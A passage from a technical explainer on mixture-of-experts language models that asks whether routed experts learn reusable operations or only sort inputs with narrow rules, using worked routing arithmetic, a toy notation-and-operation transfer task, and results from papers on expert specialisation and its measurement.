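# Do specialised experts in neural networks generalise, or only classify their inputs?

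## What is an expert, and what would it mean for one to generalise or only to classify?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, chooses the few experts that process each input. Liu (2024), in *Mixture of Experts*, traces the method to 1991. It has since become a standard design for large language models.

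A mixture-of-experts model saves computation because it can store far more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) than it uses at any moment. A dense model, one without routing, runs all its parameters on every input. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion run on any one piece of text. The gap has since widened, and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 1.6 trillion parameters for its Pro model, with 49 billion, about 3%, active at a time.

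Despite the name, an expert in the usual design has no assigned subject. The router and the experts learn together, mostly from the errors in the model's predictions, and the experts come to handle different inputs. An expert that handles Roman numerals, for example, might have learned a solution that works only for them, or it might have learned an operation, such as adding two quantities, that would also work on kinds of input it never received in training. Which of these it learned affects how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

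(The word has a looser use too. DeepSeek-AI also calls "experts" the separate whole models that it trained on mathematics, coding and other fields before merging their abilities into one. Those are not experts in the sense meant here.)

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector changes from layer to layer, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state, h. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single feed-forward network with several, called experts, each with its own weights.

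The rest follows the description in Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. The router is a matrix P with one row per expert, and multiplying it by h gives Ph, a list with one score per expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, a set S, and skips the others. It turns the scores into positive weights, usually with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Every expert in S processes h, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

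y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the experts i in S, with gᵢ = softmax(Ph)ᵢ

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i. The network then adds y to the token's existing vector, so the layer outputs h + y.

A simple example of the arithmetic has four experts, k = 2, and a hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, 1). It omits a rescaling step that real models apply to the hidden state first.

| Expert | Row of P | Score | Softmax weight | Runs? |
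|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.502 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.185 | no |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.304 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | 0.009 | no |

Suppose expert 1 returns (4, 0) and expert 3 returns (0, 2). Then y = 0.502 × (4, 0) + 0.304 × (0, 2) = (2.01, 0.61), and the token moves on as (4.01, 1.61). A token with h = (−1, 2) would get the scores −1, 2, 0.5 and 1, so it would go to experts 2 and 4 and use none of the expert weights that processed (2, 1).

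The two weights add up to 0.81 because the softmax ran over all four experts, as in OLMoE. Other designs rescale the selected experts' weights to add up to 1, which here would give 0.62 and 0.38, and a somewhat larger y of (2.49, 0.76).

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert can return a vector close to zero, so selection alone does not show that an expert contributed much to the output. If expert 3 had returned (0, 0.01), a count of routing decisions would still have included it as active.

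### Load balancing and the parts that every token shares

Without some correction, training tends to leave most experts idle. Liu describes a rich-get-richer effect in which an expert that happens to get more tokens early on also gets more training, improves, and attracts still more tokens. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) makes the same point about gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. Without correction, the router usually sends tokens to a small subset of the experts, and only those experts receive gradients.

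Load balancing is the counterweight. One common form, which Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write out, adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = α Σ fᵢ mᵢ, summed over all routed experts

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that select expert i, scaled so that an even spread gives 1. The expert's average routing weight is mᵢ, and α sets the strength. If every token looked like (2, 1) in the small case, experts 1 and 3 would each have f = 2 and the others would have f = 0. The sum would be 2 × 0.502 + 2 × 0.304 = 1.61, compared with 1 for an even spread, so training would push the weights of experts 1 and 3 down.

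A newer form of balancing changes the selection directly. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes a design in which each expert has a bias, which the layer adds to the expert's score when it picks the top k but leaves out when it computes the mixing weights. A logistic function first maps each score to between 0 and 1, which turns the four scores above into 0.88, 0.73, 0.82 and 0.12. Adding a bias of 0.1 to expert 2 raises its score to 0.83, just above expert 3's, so the token goes to expert 2 instead of expert 3 even though the token itself hasn't changed. DeepSeek-V4 balances its experts mostly this way.

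A map of which tokens go to which expert reflects both what reduces prediction error and what spreads the load, so a boundary between two experts' inputs need not mark a difference in what those inputs require. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that balancing can even split a subject between experts. A small training batch contains text on only a few subjects, but the balancing penalty still favours using every expert, so tokens from one subject have to go to different experts. This argument is a theoretical reason to expect such splitting, not a demonstration that balancing causes it.

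Some designs include a few shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. The layer adds their output to the weighted sum. Dai and colleagues included shared experts in DeepSeekMoE because they reasoned that all tokens need some common knowledge, which several routed experts would otherwise each learn separately. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, six of which process each token.

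*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports ablations on three trained checkpoints in which removing a shared expert hurt text prediction far more than removing a routed one. The layer's output also varied less with the choice of routed experts when shared experts were present. Some models have no shared experts. Muennighoff and colleagues judged them ineffective and left them out of OLMoE, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model with 128 experts per layer and eight active, has none.

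In all of these designs, each layer applies the same attention weights to every token, whichever experts the token is routed to. The layers also share a residual stream, a running vector to which each attention step and expert layer adds its output, so later routers and experts can use what earlier layers added. A model may therefore handle an unfamiliar input well because of its attention layers or a shared expert, while the routed experts contribute little.

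### Recall, new cases and new combinations

A model can answer correctly using abilities that differ greatly in how far they extend to new problems. The least demanding is recall, which a lookup table could do equally well. For example, a model trained on the problem XII + IV can return 16 from memory when given the same problem again.

Handling new cases within a known category requires more than memorising the training examples. If a model was trained on many sums in Roman numerals but never on XXI + IX, and it answers that sum with 30, it must have learned something about adding Roman numerals in general. Most standard tests of machine-learning systems measure this ability, because their examples come from the same sources as the training data.

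Transfer means applying an operation to a category of input, or in a combination, where it never appeared in training. For example, a model transfers multiplication if it can multiply Roman numerals after training on multiplication only with digits and on Roman numerals only in other tasks.

The two accounts of what experts learn differ over transfer. In the classification account, the router identifies an input's category and the expert applies a solution that works only within that category. Such an expert can recall, and it may be excellent on new cases from that category. The transfer account holds that experts contain operations that also work on categories, or combinations, that never appeared together in training.

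An expert can fit the classification account without having merely memorised its inputs. For example, an expert that correctly adds any two Roman numerals has generalised within that task, but it still fits the account if its solution is useless everywhere else. Neither account has to hold for a whole model, since some experts in some layers could fit one and the rest could fit the other.

The router classifies by construction, because it takes a vector and returns one of a finite number of sets of k experts. Four experts with k = 2 allow at most six sets. With 64 experts and k = 8, as in OLMoE, the number is 4,426,165,368, a count that Dai and colleagues give in arguing for many small experts. A learned router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state, so similar states get similar scores, and Wang and colleagues base a geometric analysis of routing on this fact. The first three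 expert layers of DeepSeek-V4 instead choose experts by a fixed hash of the token's identity number, which is still a classifier, although its classes are not learned.

Evidence that a router sorts its inputs is therefore consistent with both accounts. The two accounts differ on what the classes are and on what the expert does with a token once it arrives.

Lasy and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about the tokens an expert receives. The tokens might form one coherent domain, such as medical text, or a collection of fine-grained features with no common subject. In the second case, they suggest, a single expert may apply several separate transforms depending on its input. So receiving three unrelated kinds of token does not show that an expert is general, because it may store a separate narrow solution for each.

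Herbst and colleagues give the example of an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Closing brackets is an operation that many other languages also need, but this expert does it only in LaTeX. We can't tell from the label "closes brackets" whether the expert would close a bracket correctly in a Python program if the router sent it a token from one, and the two accounts imply different answers.

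### Twenty pairs, sixteen of them trained

A small arithmetic task illustrates the disagreement. A model receives two whole numbers from 1 to 50, written in one of four notations, and one of five operations to apply to them. It always answers in ordinary digits, so the notation varies only in the input. Training covers 16 of the 20 possible pairs of notation and operation.

| | Add | Subtract | Multiply | Divide | Remainder |
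|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (12) | trained | trained | trained | trained | held out |
| Roman numerals (XII) | trained | trained | held out | trained | trained |
| Binary (1100) | trained | held out | trained | trained | trained |
| Words (twelve) | trained | trained | trained | held out | trained |

Each empty spot in the training set is a held-out combination, a test case whose parts each occurred in training but never together. The four held-out combinations must be chosen so that every notation and every operation still occurs in some trained pair. If training left out multiplication in all four notations, no part of the model could have learned to multiply, and we could not learn from its failure how its experts divide the work. The same is true of a notation left out of training.

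That condition is necessary but not sufficient for a good test. Five well-chosen pairs would cover all the notations and operations, but each operation would then occur in only one notation, so training would do little to make the model separate operation from notation. In the table above, every operation occurs in at least three notations.

Each pair contains 50 × 50 = 2,500 problems. Suppose the network trains on 2,000 problems from each of the 16 training pairs, or 32,000 in all. Testing it on these same problems measures recall. The remaining 500 problems in each training pair, 8,000 in all, test new cases within a known category. Only the 10,000 problems in the four held-out pairs test transfer.

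Suppose the model learns a separate solution for each trained pair. One expert handles addition in Roman numerals, another handles addition in binary, and so on for all sixteen pairs, while the router identifies which pair each problem belongs to. If each solution is correct, the model solves all 32,000 training problems and all 8,000 new ones, so it would get a perfect score on an ordinary test.

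A model with separate solutions has no suitable expert for XII × IV. The top-k rule always selects k experts, so the token still goes to those that score highest. The expert for Roman addition would return 16, the answer to XII + IV. It would be right on only one of the 2,500 problems in this pair, II × II, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. The expert for multiplication in digits has never processed a Roman numeral, so its output could be anything. Adding the two experts' outputs would not help either, because there is no particular reason for the sum to encode 48. If a model learns separate solutions, its accuracy should therefore collapse on all four held-out pairs, and its errors should often look like correct answers to a neighbouring problem.

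The alternative is nine modules. Four of them each read one notation and write the two quantities into the residual stream in a common internal form. The other five each carry out one operation on quantities in that form. The readers and the operation modules have to sit in different layers because the selected experts within a layer all receive the same h, so an operation module could not use the output of a reader in the same layer.

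Given XII × IV, the Roman reader converts the numerals to 12 and 4, and the multiplication module, which was trained on digits, binary and words, returns 48. If the network is arranged this way, its accuracy should be roughly the same on the held-out pairs as on the trained ones. It would also need only twenty modules to cover the hundred pairs made by ten notations and ten operations. This arrangement involves just as much classification as the other, but the classes are different, because one router sorts tokens by notation and a later one sorts them by operation. Reuse means that the same weights perform the same operation on different kinds of input, as the multiplication module does for three notations in training.

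The nine modules work on new pairs only if they share one internal form for quantities. If the Roman reader produced its own form, and the modules for addition, subtraction, division and remainder had each learned to accept both that form and the common one, the system would still solve every problem it was trained on. But it would fail on XII × IV, because the multiplication module was never trained on the Roman form. Separate modules for reading and for operations are therefore not enough for transfer.

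Intermediate arrangements are also possible. Digits and binary both use place value, so a model might use one set of operation modules for those two notations but learn a separate solution for each pairing of an operation with Roman numerals or number words. It would then manage remainders in digits and subtraction in binary, but fail at multiplication in Roman numerals and division in words. Apart from lucky guesses, it would get 5,000 of the 10,000 transfer problems right, and the 50% average would not show that it succeeds on some pairs and fails on the others.

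The parts of the network that process every token also make it harder to attribute the model's success to its routed experts. Attention and earlier layers might convert all four notations into a common representation of quantity before the token reaches the router under study. An operation expert in that layer would then succeed on all four held-out pairs, even though the translation happened elsewhere. Alternatively, an always-on shared expert might do the arithmetic. The model could then solve all 10,000 problems while its routed experts held only sixteen narrow solutions.

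## Why might specialisation produce sorting without generalisation?

Sixteen separate solutions would be a wasteful way to learn five operations, but there are reasons to expect training to produce something like them. The argument doesn't seem to have a canonical statement. The version below is a reconstruction, partly from work on why mixtures of experts learn well and partly from complaints about what their experts miss. It has four premises:

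1. An expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it. (True by construction.)
2. The training loss depends on the output of the experts that ran. It includes no reward for a solution that would also work on other experts' tokens. (True by construction for the usual loss.)
3. Splitting a hard problem into easier regions can lower the loss, and training finds such splits. (Proven for some artificial data and measured on small tasks.)
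4. Within its region, an expert settles on a rule that works only there, even when a more general rule would fit equally well. (Assumed.)

If premises 1 to 3 hold, a model could score well on familiar kinds of input by recognising which region an input falls in and applying a local rule. To conclude that the experts in real models actually work this way, we also need the premise about local rules, which is the hardest of the four to support.

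### What reaches an expert during training

An expert's weights affect the layer's output only through the term gᵢEᵢ(h), so the gradient for those weights carries a factor of gᵢ. Top-k selection makes that factor zero for every expert it leaves out. In the four-expert example above, the token with h = (2, 1) was routed to experts 1 and 3. Training on that token would scale the gradient by 0.502 for expert 1 and 0.304 for expert 3, and would not change experts 2 and 4.

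With eight of 64 experts active and an even load, each expert processes one eighth of the tokens on average. With six of 384 active, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share falls to one in 64. These shares can still be a lot of text, since an eighth of 100 billion tokens is 12.5 billion. An expert that received a random eighth would also see every subject and language that the model sees, so the premise matters only if the router concentrates certain kinds of token on certain experts. Dai and colleagues worried about the opposite problem. They argued that in models with only 8 or 16 experts, each expert receives such varied tokens that it has to store unrelated kinds of knowledge together.

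The premise also covers only the expert's own weights. The attention layers train on every token and help build the hidden state that the expert receives. If attention passes a token's vector to later tokens, errors in predicting what follows those tokens also send gradients back to the expert that processed the earlier token. An expert that handles only Roman numerals therefore gets some feedback on whether the rest of the network can use its output, which could push it towards the shared representation of quantities that transfer requires.

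Dividing a network into experts may limit superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features that rarely occur together use overlapping sets of neurons. A dense layer can do this with features from all of its training text. An expert that sees a narrower range of text has fewer chances to overlap features this way, and other experts in the same layer can't use its intermediate results.

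This worry is most serious for isolated experts. *Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data* (2026) discusses generative models whose experts train on separate datasets with no contact. The outputs of such experts are not naturally compatible, and combining them gives much worse results than training one model on the pooled data. Experts in a language model are less isolated, because they train together and share a residual stream. The isolated case shows that experts develop a common form only if something in training produces it.

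The training loss neither directly rewards nor penalises shared solutions. It may reward them indirectly, because learning an operation once leaves parameters free for other uses. This indirect reward is plausibly weaker in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one, because the mixture-of-experts design is meant to add parameters with little extra computation.

### Dividing a task between simple experts

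Specialisation began as a remedy for poor generalisation. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addresses the problem of interference. When a single network learns several subtasks, weight changes that help with one can undo what it learned for another, so it learns slowly and generalises badly. If separate experts handle the subtasks, an error on one subtask changes only the experts that worked on it.

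They also designed a training objective that makes the experts compete. Suppose the right answer is 10, expert 1 returns 9, expert 2 returns 12, and each has a weight of one half. The blended output is 10.5. An objective that compares only the blend with the right answer would lower both outputs, which moves expert 1 further from 10. Jacobs and colleagues compared each expert with the right answer separately:

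error = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

Here d is the desired output, oᵢ is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Both experts now move towards 10. The pull on each expert is its distance from 10 multiplied by its share of the sum. The shares are 0.82 for expert 1 and 0.18 for expert 2, so the pull is 0.82 on expert 1 and only 0.36 on expert 2, even though expert 2 is further from 10. The expert that is already better at a case learns more from it, so small early advantages grow until one expert handles each case.

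Current language models aren't trained this way. Their layers output a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, and the loss depends on that sum, so experts that run together have to adjust to each other, as in the blended case. The description of an expert solving its region alone is therefore more accurate when the router picks one expert than when it picks eight.

Choosing several experts also allows new combinations. There are about 4.4 billion possible sets of eight from 64 experts, so a token of an unfamiliar kind could go to a set that never ran together in training, with each expert contributing something it learned from other kinds of token. But the router may use only a small fraction of those sets, and the summed output of a new set might not be useful.

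Jacobs and colleagues tested their system on four vowels spoken by 75 people. The inputs were the first two formants of each vowel, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, and each expert could separate vowels only with a single straight line. In a typical run, one expert learned to separate the first pair, one or two others learned to separate the second, and the rest went unused.

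Four experts needed 1,124 passes through the data on average, about half the 2,209 needed by a single network with six hidden units. Every system then got 90% right on the 25 speakers who were not in the training data, so dividing the task made learning faster but did not affect generalisation to new speakers. No expert was tested on the pair of vowels it hadn't learned, and the best dividing lines for the two pairs are different.

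Dividing the task did improve generalisation on a harder version with ten vowels. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) report errors on new speakers of 15.1% for the mixture and 23.3% for a single network. In another version, the router also received the speaker's identity, and the mixture grouped speakers roughly into men, women and children. In one run, a single expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children. For each new speaker, Nowlan and Hinton picked an expert using one recording each of three vowels. The error on the speaker's other 17 recordings was 6.4%.

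In that experiment, the system generalised by sorting, handling an unfamiliar voice by finding the group the voice most resembled. "Sorting without generalisation" is therefore too strong as a general description. Sorting can work very well for new cases within a known category, but it is less clear whether it allows transfer to cases where no known group has the right rule.

In his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton says that inputs should be clustered by whether a single simple model can capture how they relate to their outputs, rather than by how similar they are to one another. By that standard, a good division of the notation task could put additions in every notation in one cluster, once an earlier layer had translated them into a common form.

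Whether a language model's router can group tokens by the operation they need depends on the hidden states it reads. Wang and colleagues argue that similarity between hidden states fully accounts for similarity in expert use, and that specialisation is therefore a property of the representations more than of the routing design. The router will tend to send two tokens to the same experts if earlier layers have placed them close together, whether because they need the same operation or because they share a notation or a subject. In the second case, the router sorts tokens by notation or subject.

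### A problem where training provably learns to sort

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) give the clearest theoretical support for the argument in *Towards Understanding the Mixture-of-Experts Layer in Deep Learning*. They study artificial data with K clusters. Each input is a collection of vectors called patches. Cluster k has a label signal vₖ and a centre signal cₖ, and all these signals are at right angles to one another.

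To generate an example, we draw two different clusters, k and k′. One patch contains vₖ with a plus or minus sign, which is the right answer. Another patch contains cₖ. A third contains vₖ′ with a random sign, as a distraction, and the remaining patches are noise. The signal strengths vary between examples.

Every input contains two label signals, each with one of two values, and a centre signal that indicates which label signal gives the correct answer. Half the time the label signals agree and the centre signal doesn't matter, but when they disagree the answer depends entirely on the centre signal.

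Chen and colleagues prove that a single expert of the kind they use gets at least 1/8 of such examples wrong if the distraction is as strong as the true signal. Their single expert gives each patch a score and adds up the scores, and a positive total means "up". A simplified version of the reasoning looks only at the cases where the flags disagree:

| Flag 1 | Flag 2 | Badge | Right answer | Required total |
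|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | down | 1 | up | a + p > 0 |
| up | down | 2 | down | a + q < 0 |
| down | up | 1 | down | b + p < 0 |
| down | up | 2 | up | b + q > 0 |

Here a and b are the scores of the two flag arrangements, and p and q are the scores of the two badges. Adding the first and last conditions gives a + b + p + q > 0, while adding the middle two gives a + b + p + q < 0. No choice of scores can satisfy both, so the expert gets at least one of the four cases wrong. These cases make up half of the data, so the error is at least 1/8.

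A mixture avoids the contradiction because the router can use the badge to choose an expert that responds mainly to the right flag. According to the main theorem, a modified form of gradient descent finds this solution. The modification rescales each expert's updates to a standard size, so that the experts learn at similar speeds. The theorem applies when the router picks one expert per input, there are somewhat more experts than clusters, there is enough training data, the routing includes some random noise and training stops early. With probability close to 1, the trained model makes no errors on the training data and almost none on new examples from the same distribution. Each expert is accurate on at least one cluster, and the router sends almost every example to an expert that is accurate on that example's cluster.

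In the proof, the router at first spreads examples almost evenly, and each expert drifts towards the cluster that its random starting weights favoured. The router learns to recognise the clusters only afterwards. At the end of the early stage, an expert has almost no error on its own cluster, but its error on every other cluster is at least a constant divided by K.

This is the closest thing to a proof that experts learn local rules, but it is limited. The guaranteed error shrinks as the number of clusters grows, so with a hundred clusters an expert could still be right about most examples from all the other clusters. The data also contain no general rule for an expert to learn, because the flags are at right angles to one another and learning to read one gives no information about how to read another.

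For the same reason, the theorem doesn't apply to new clusters. If we added a cluster whose badge and flag were both new and at right angles to everything in training, the router would have learned nothing about the badge and the experts nothing about the flag, so accuracy should be close to chance. A dense network would do no better, because the training data doesn't show which direction of the new flag means "up". The theorem establishes that gradient descent can find sorting with local rules when this is the best solution available. It doesn't establish what happens when a reusable operation would also solve the problem.

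The accompanying experiments support the theorem. On four clusters, with slightly different signal strengths, a mixture of eight nonlinear experts classified 99.5% of new examples correctly, compared with 79.5% for a single nonlinear expert. A mixture of linear experts could in principle represent the perfect solution, but training reached only 93.0% and left the clusters mixed across experts. Training may not find a good arrangement even when one exists, and this applies to reusable operations as much as to sorting.

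Splitting a task among experts also helps only on some data. Chen and colleagues compared mixtures with single networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found no real gain. With the strongest network they tried, the mixture scored 95.3% and the single network 95.5%. When the task was to tell whether a photograph had been rotated, the mixture reached 92.6% and the single network 88.2%. They attribute the difference to clusters in the rotation data, where the kind of object in the photograph is separate from whether it was rotated. Sorting can also appear in ordinary image classification. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) reports that most experts in its trained models were strongly tied to one or two classes of image, while one or two experts served many classes.

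### How far sorting alone can go

In the extreme case, an expert returns the same number for every input. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* that, with enough of these experts, a top-k router can still approximate any bounded continuous function on a limited range of inputs as closely as we like.

For example, suppose the task is to return a number x between 0 and 1 unchanged. Ten experts that each return a fixed number can divide the range into ten equal intervals and return the midpoints, 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. The error is then at most 0.05. With a hundred experts it is at most 0.005, and any test that draws its numbers from the same range will show the improvement. But if the input is 3, the first system returns 0.95 and the second returns 0.995. A single expert that copied its input would be right for every number, including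 those outside the range.

Constant experts become expensive when inputs have many dimensions. He and colleagues bound the largest error for M experts with K active by

L√d / (2⌊(M/K)^(1/d)⌋)

where d is the number of input dimensions, L limits how steeply the target function can change, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With one dimension, L = 1, M = 10 and K = 1, this gives the 0.05 above. With ten dimensions and one active expert, it takes 1,024 experts just to halve the bound for a single expert. Hidden states in language models have far more than ten dimensions, so a model that only sorted would need an impossible number of regions unless the inputs had a much simpler structure. Real experts compute something within their regions, and the result for constant experts only shows how little they need to compute in order to do well on familiar inputs. It is also a result about what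 a mixture can represent, with no guarantee about what training finds.

### The "narrow vision" problem

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MoDE*, think that routing harms experts even on their own share of the data, a problem they call "narrow vision". They argue that an expert needs only a few features to classify most of its examples correctly. Once it has learned those, it has few examples left from which to learn others, and it memorises the remaining examples. Features that would help on new examples may be ones that only another expert has learned.

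Their remedy adds a term to the loss that grows with the difference between the experts' outputs, so each expert learns partly from the others. With two experts, the term is α × mean((e₁ − e₂)²), where e₁ and e₂ are the outputs and α sets the strength. They examined the effect closely on a dataset of 2,000 examples in ten classes. To measure each expert separately, they gave it full weight on the test examples for which the router preferred it.

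| Strength of the added term | Expert 1 on its own share | Expert 2 on its own share | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Mild (α = 0.01) | 95.3% | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Heavy (α = 100) | 96.0% | 95.9% | 94.5% |

Mild sharing helped both experts, while heavy sharing made them give identical answers and removed the gain for the model as a whole. This suggests that the usual loss can leave useful shared features unlearned. However, all the accuracies were measured on new examples of familiar kinds, so they don't measure whether mild sharing would help with transfer.

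Xie and colleagues report a more direct sign of narrowness in the same analysis. Without the added term, the two experts had a consistency score of 0.015, where 1 means they always give the same answer. If the score is the share of test examples on which they agree, each expert must have been wrong on nearly all of the other's examples. This is probably because one expert had taken mostly seven of the classes and the other the remaining three, and an expert that rarely trains on a class is unlikely to predict it. With the mild term, the score rose to 0.61 and the experts still kept their specialities.

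These models were small, and most had two experts that both ran on every input. The added term raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On the largest translation dataset, from English to German, it raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, only from 29.10 to 29.48. Testing a large language model for the same narrowness would require sending tokens to experts that the router did not choose.

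In *Revisiting single-gated Mixtures of Experts*, Royer, Karmanov and colleagues (2022) argue that in image classification, a mixture of experts overfits more easily than one model trained on everything, because each expert has only a local view of the training set. They also warn that experts that start as copies of a general model, as theirs do, can forget classes that the router never sends them.

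Royer and colleagues ran a general model on every image and combined its answer with that of the chosen expert. They also found that it often helped to train experts on some images from outside their own region. On a set of small photographs in 200 classes, one such system reached 63.4% accuracy, against 60.4% for a single network that used slightly more computation. The general model's role is much like that of the shared experts in language models, a design that He and colleagues support with a statistical argument. If shared experts do handle what all inputs have in common, narrow routed experts would do less damage to the model as a whole, but they would remain just as narrow.

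### Narrow rules in models without a router

Networks can learn narrow rules without any routing. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four dense language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the output of one component at a time with its value from a different problem and measured how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

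Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules about the numbers involved. One neuron, for example, fired on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of answers in that range. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29% from a starting level of 95%, and it fell by less on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or plain memorisation.

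A collection of narrow rules can answer problems that the model has never seen. Suppose that, besides the neuron for results between 150 and 180, other neurons promote results that end in 8 and results below 165. Only 158 fits all three, so together the neurons can produce the answer to 226 − 68 even if that problem never appeared in training. The same could be true of experts, whose outputs are also added together. A model made of narrow parts therefore isn't necessarily as narrow as each part, although Llama3-8B did make mistakes that a correct algorithm would not.

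The evidence has limits. The researchers defined the types of rule themselves. The models read each number up to a certain size as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently. The rules were also only partly specific to an operation, since only about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered for that operation alone.

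Each of these neurons works a little like an expert with its own router, because it responds to one pattern and contributes one kind of output. A mixture-of-experts layer also has a router that selects whole blocks of neurons at once. If the router leaves out an expert, the rules stored in it contribute nothing, however well they fit the input, whereas any rule that fits can contribute in a dense layer. Routing could make narrow rules more harmful in this way, but finding a narrow rule inside an expert doesn't show that it has. That would require evidence that a comparable dense model, trained on the same data, handles the same inputs with a broader rule.

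## What evidence would tell the two accounts apart?

The easiest evidence to collect about experts is how many tokens the router sent to each one. We can't use these counts to choose between the classification account and the transfer account, because two models can route every input identically and still have learned different things.

### Two models with the same routing table

Take the task with four notations and five operations again, and suppose that two models each have a layer of five experts, one of which runs on each problem. Both routers choose the expert by the operation sign. The 8,000 new problems from the sixteen trained pairs would then reach the experts as follows. (All results for these two models are invented for illustration.)

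| Expert | Digits | Roman | Binary | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Subtract | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Multiply | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Divide | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Remainder | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

In the single-rule model, earlier layers convert every notation into a common form, and the multiplication expert applies one procedure to it. In the patchwork model, inputs reach the expert in a different form for each notation, and the expert stores a separate procedure for each of the three notations it was trained on.

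| Model | Accuracy on new problems in trained pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-rule | 99% | 97% |
| Patchwork | 99% | 2% |

Both models route problems the same way, even held-out ones. They send XII × IV to the multiplication expert, but only the single-rule model's expert has a procedure that works on it. Sorting by operation therefore doesn't show that the transfer account is right, because the patchwork model does it too.

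Wang and colleagues found in five trained models that tokens with very different hidden states sometimes got similar router scores. One expert can therefore receive several quite different kinds of vector, which makes a patchwork possible.

### What the common measures capture

Domain purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common domain, averaged over all E experts:

purity = (1/E) Σ maxd fᵢ(d) / fᵢ, summed over the experts i

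Here fᵢ is the share of all tokens that go to expert i, fᵢ(d) is the share that go there from domain d, and maxd takes the largest value across domains. If we treat the five operations as domains, both toy models have a purity of 1. If we treat the notations as domains, the addition expert scores 0.25 and the others 0.33, for an average of 0.32. The same routing can therefore look perfectly or barely specialised, depending on which categories we choose.

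Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, built a setting at Amazon with unusually clear categories. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, which they picked mainly for their different scripts. Each model had 32 experts with four active per token, so four experts could serve each language. For comparison, they built a reference router that blocks every expert outside the group for a token's language.

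Some tokens, such as digits, punctuation and names, occur in all eight languages, so Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to find the tokens that can be matched to a language. The reference router worked best when it limited the choice of experts for about half of the tokens and let the rest go to any expert. The model then predicted new text better than it did with any learned router they tried, but when the reference router restricted all tokens, the model did worse than with learned routing.

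Sorting by language clearly helped, but the new text came from the same eight languages, so the result concerns new cases within known categories. Purity counts only language-specific tokens, leaving out the digits and punctuation, where reuse across languages would be easiest to find. It also depends on how the model balances the load across its experts. Falke and colleagues found that making the use of experts more even reduced purity more when they balanced the load within single sequences, each from one language, than when they balanced it over many sequences.

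Mutual information measures how much we learn about an input's category from knowing which expert received it:

I = Σ p(c, i) log₂ [p(c, i) / (p(c) p(i))], summed over categories c and experts i

Here p(c, i) is the share of tokens that come from category c and go to expert i, and p(c) and p(i) are the overall shares for that category and that expert. The result is zero if routing is unrelated to category. In the toy models it is 2.31 bits for operations, the highest possible value, because the expert identifies the operation exactly.

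The mutual information for notations is 0.31 bits, although neither router responds to notation. All of it comes from the four gaps in the table. For example, the data contained no multiplication problems in Roman numerals, so a problem sent to the multiplication expert can't have been in Roman numerals. With all twenty pairs present, the value would be zero. Uneven data can therefore create mutual information that doesn't reflect what the router detects.

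Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, use a reversed and rescaled version in which 0 means each module handles exactly one of the rules that generated the data. They could do this because they wrote the rules themselves, but nobody has a list of the rules behind ordinary text.

Mutual information can also measure the router's scores without measuring the experts. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) includes a control in which training shapes the routing scores as usual but every module runs on every input. The scores there could closely track an image's class even though the router never excludes a module.

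Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the mix of inputs that one expert receives with the average mix in its layer:

Sᵢ = ½ KL(Pᵢ ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(Pᵢ + Q)

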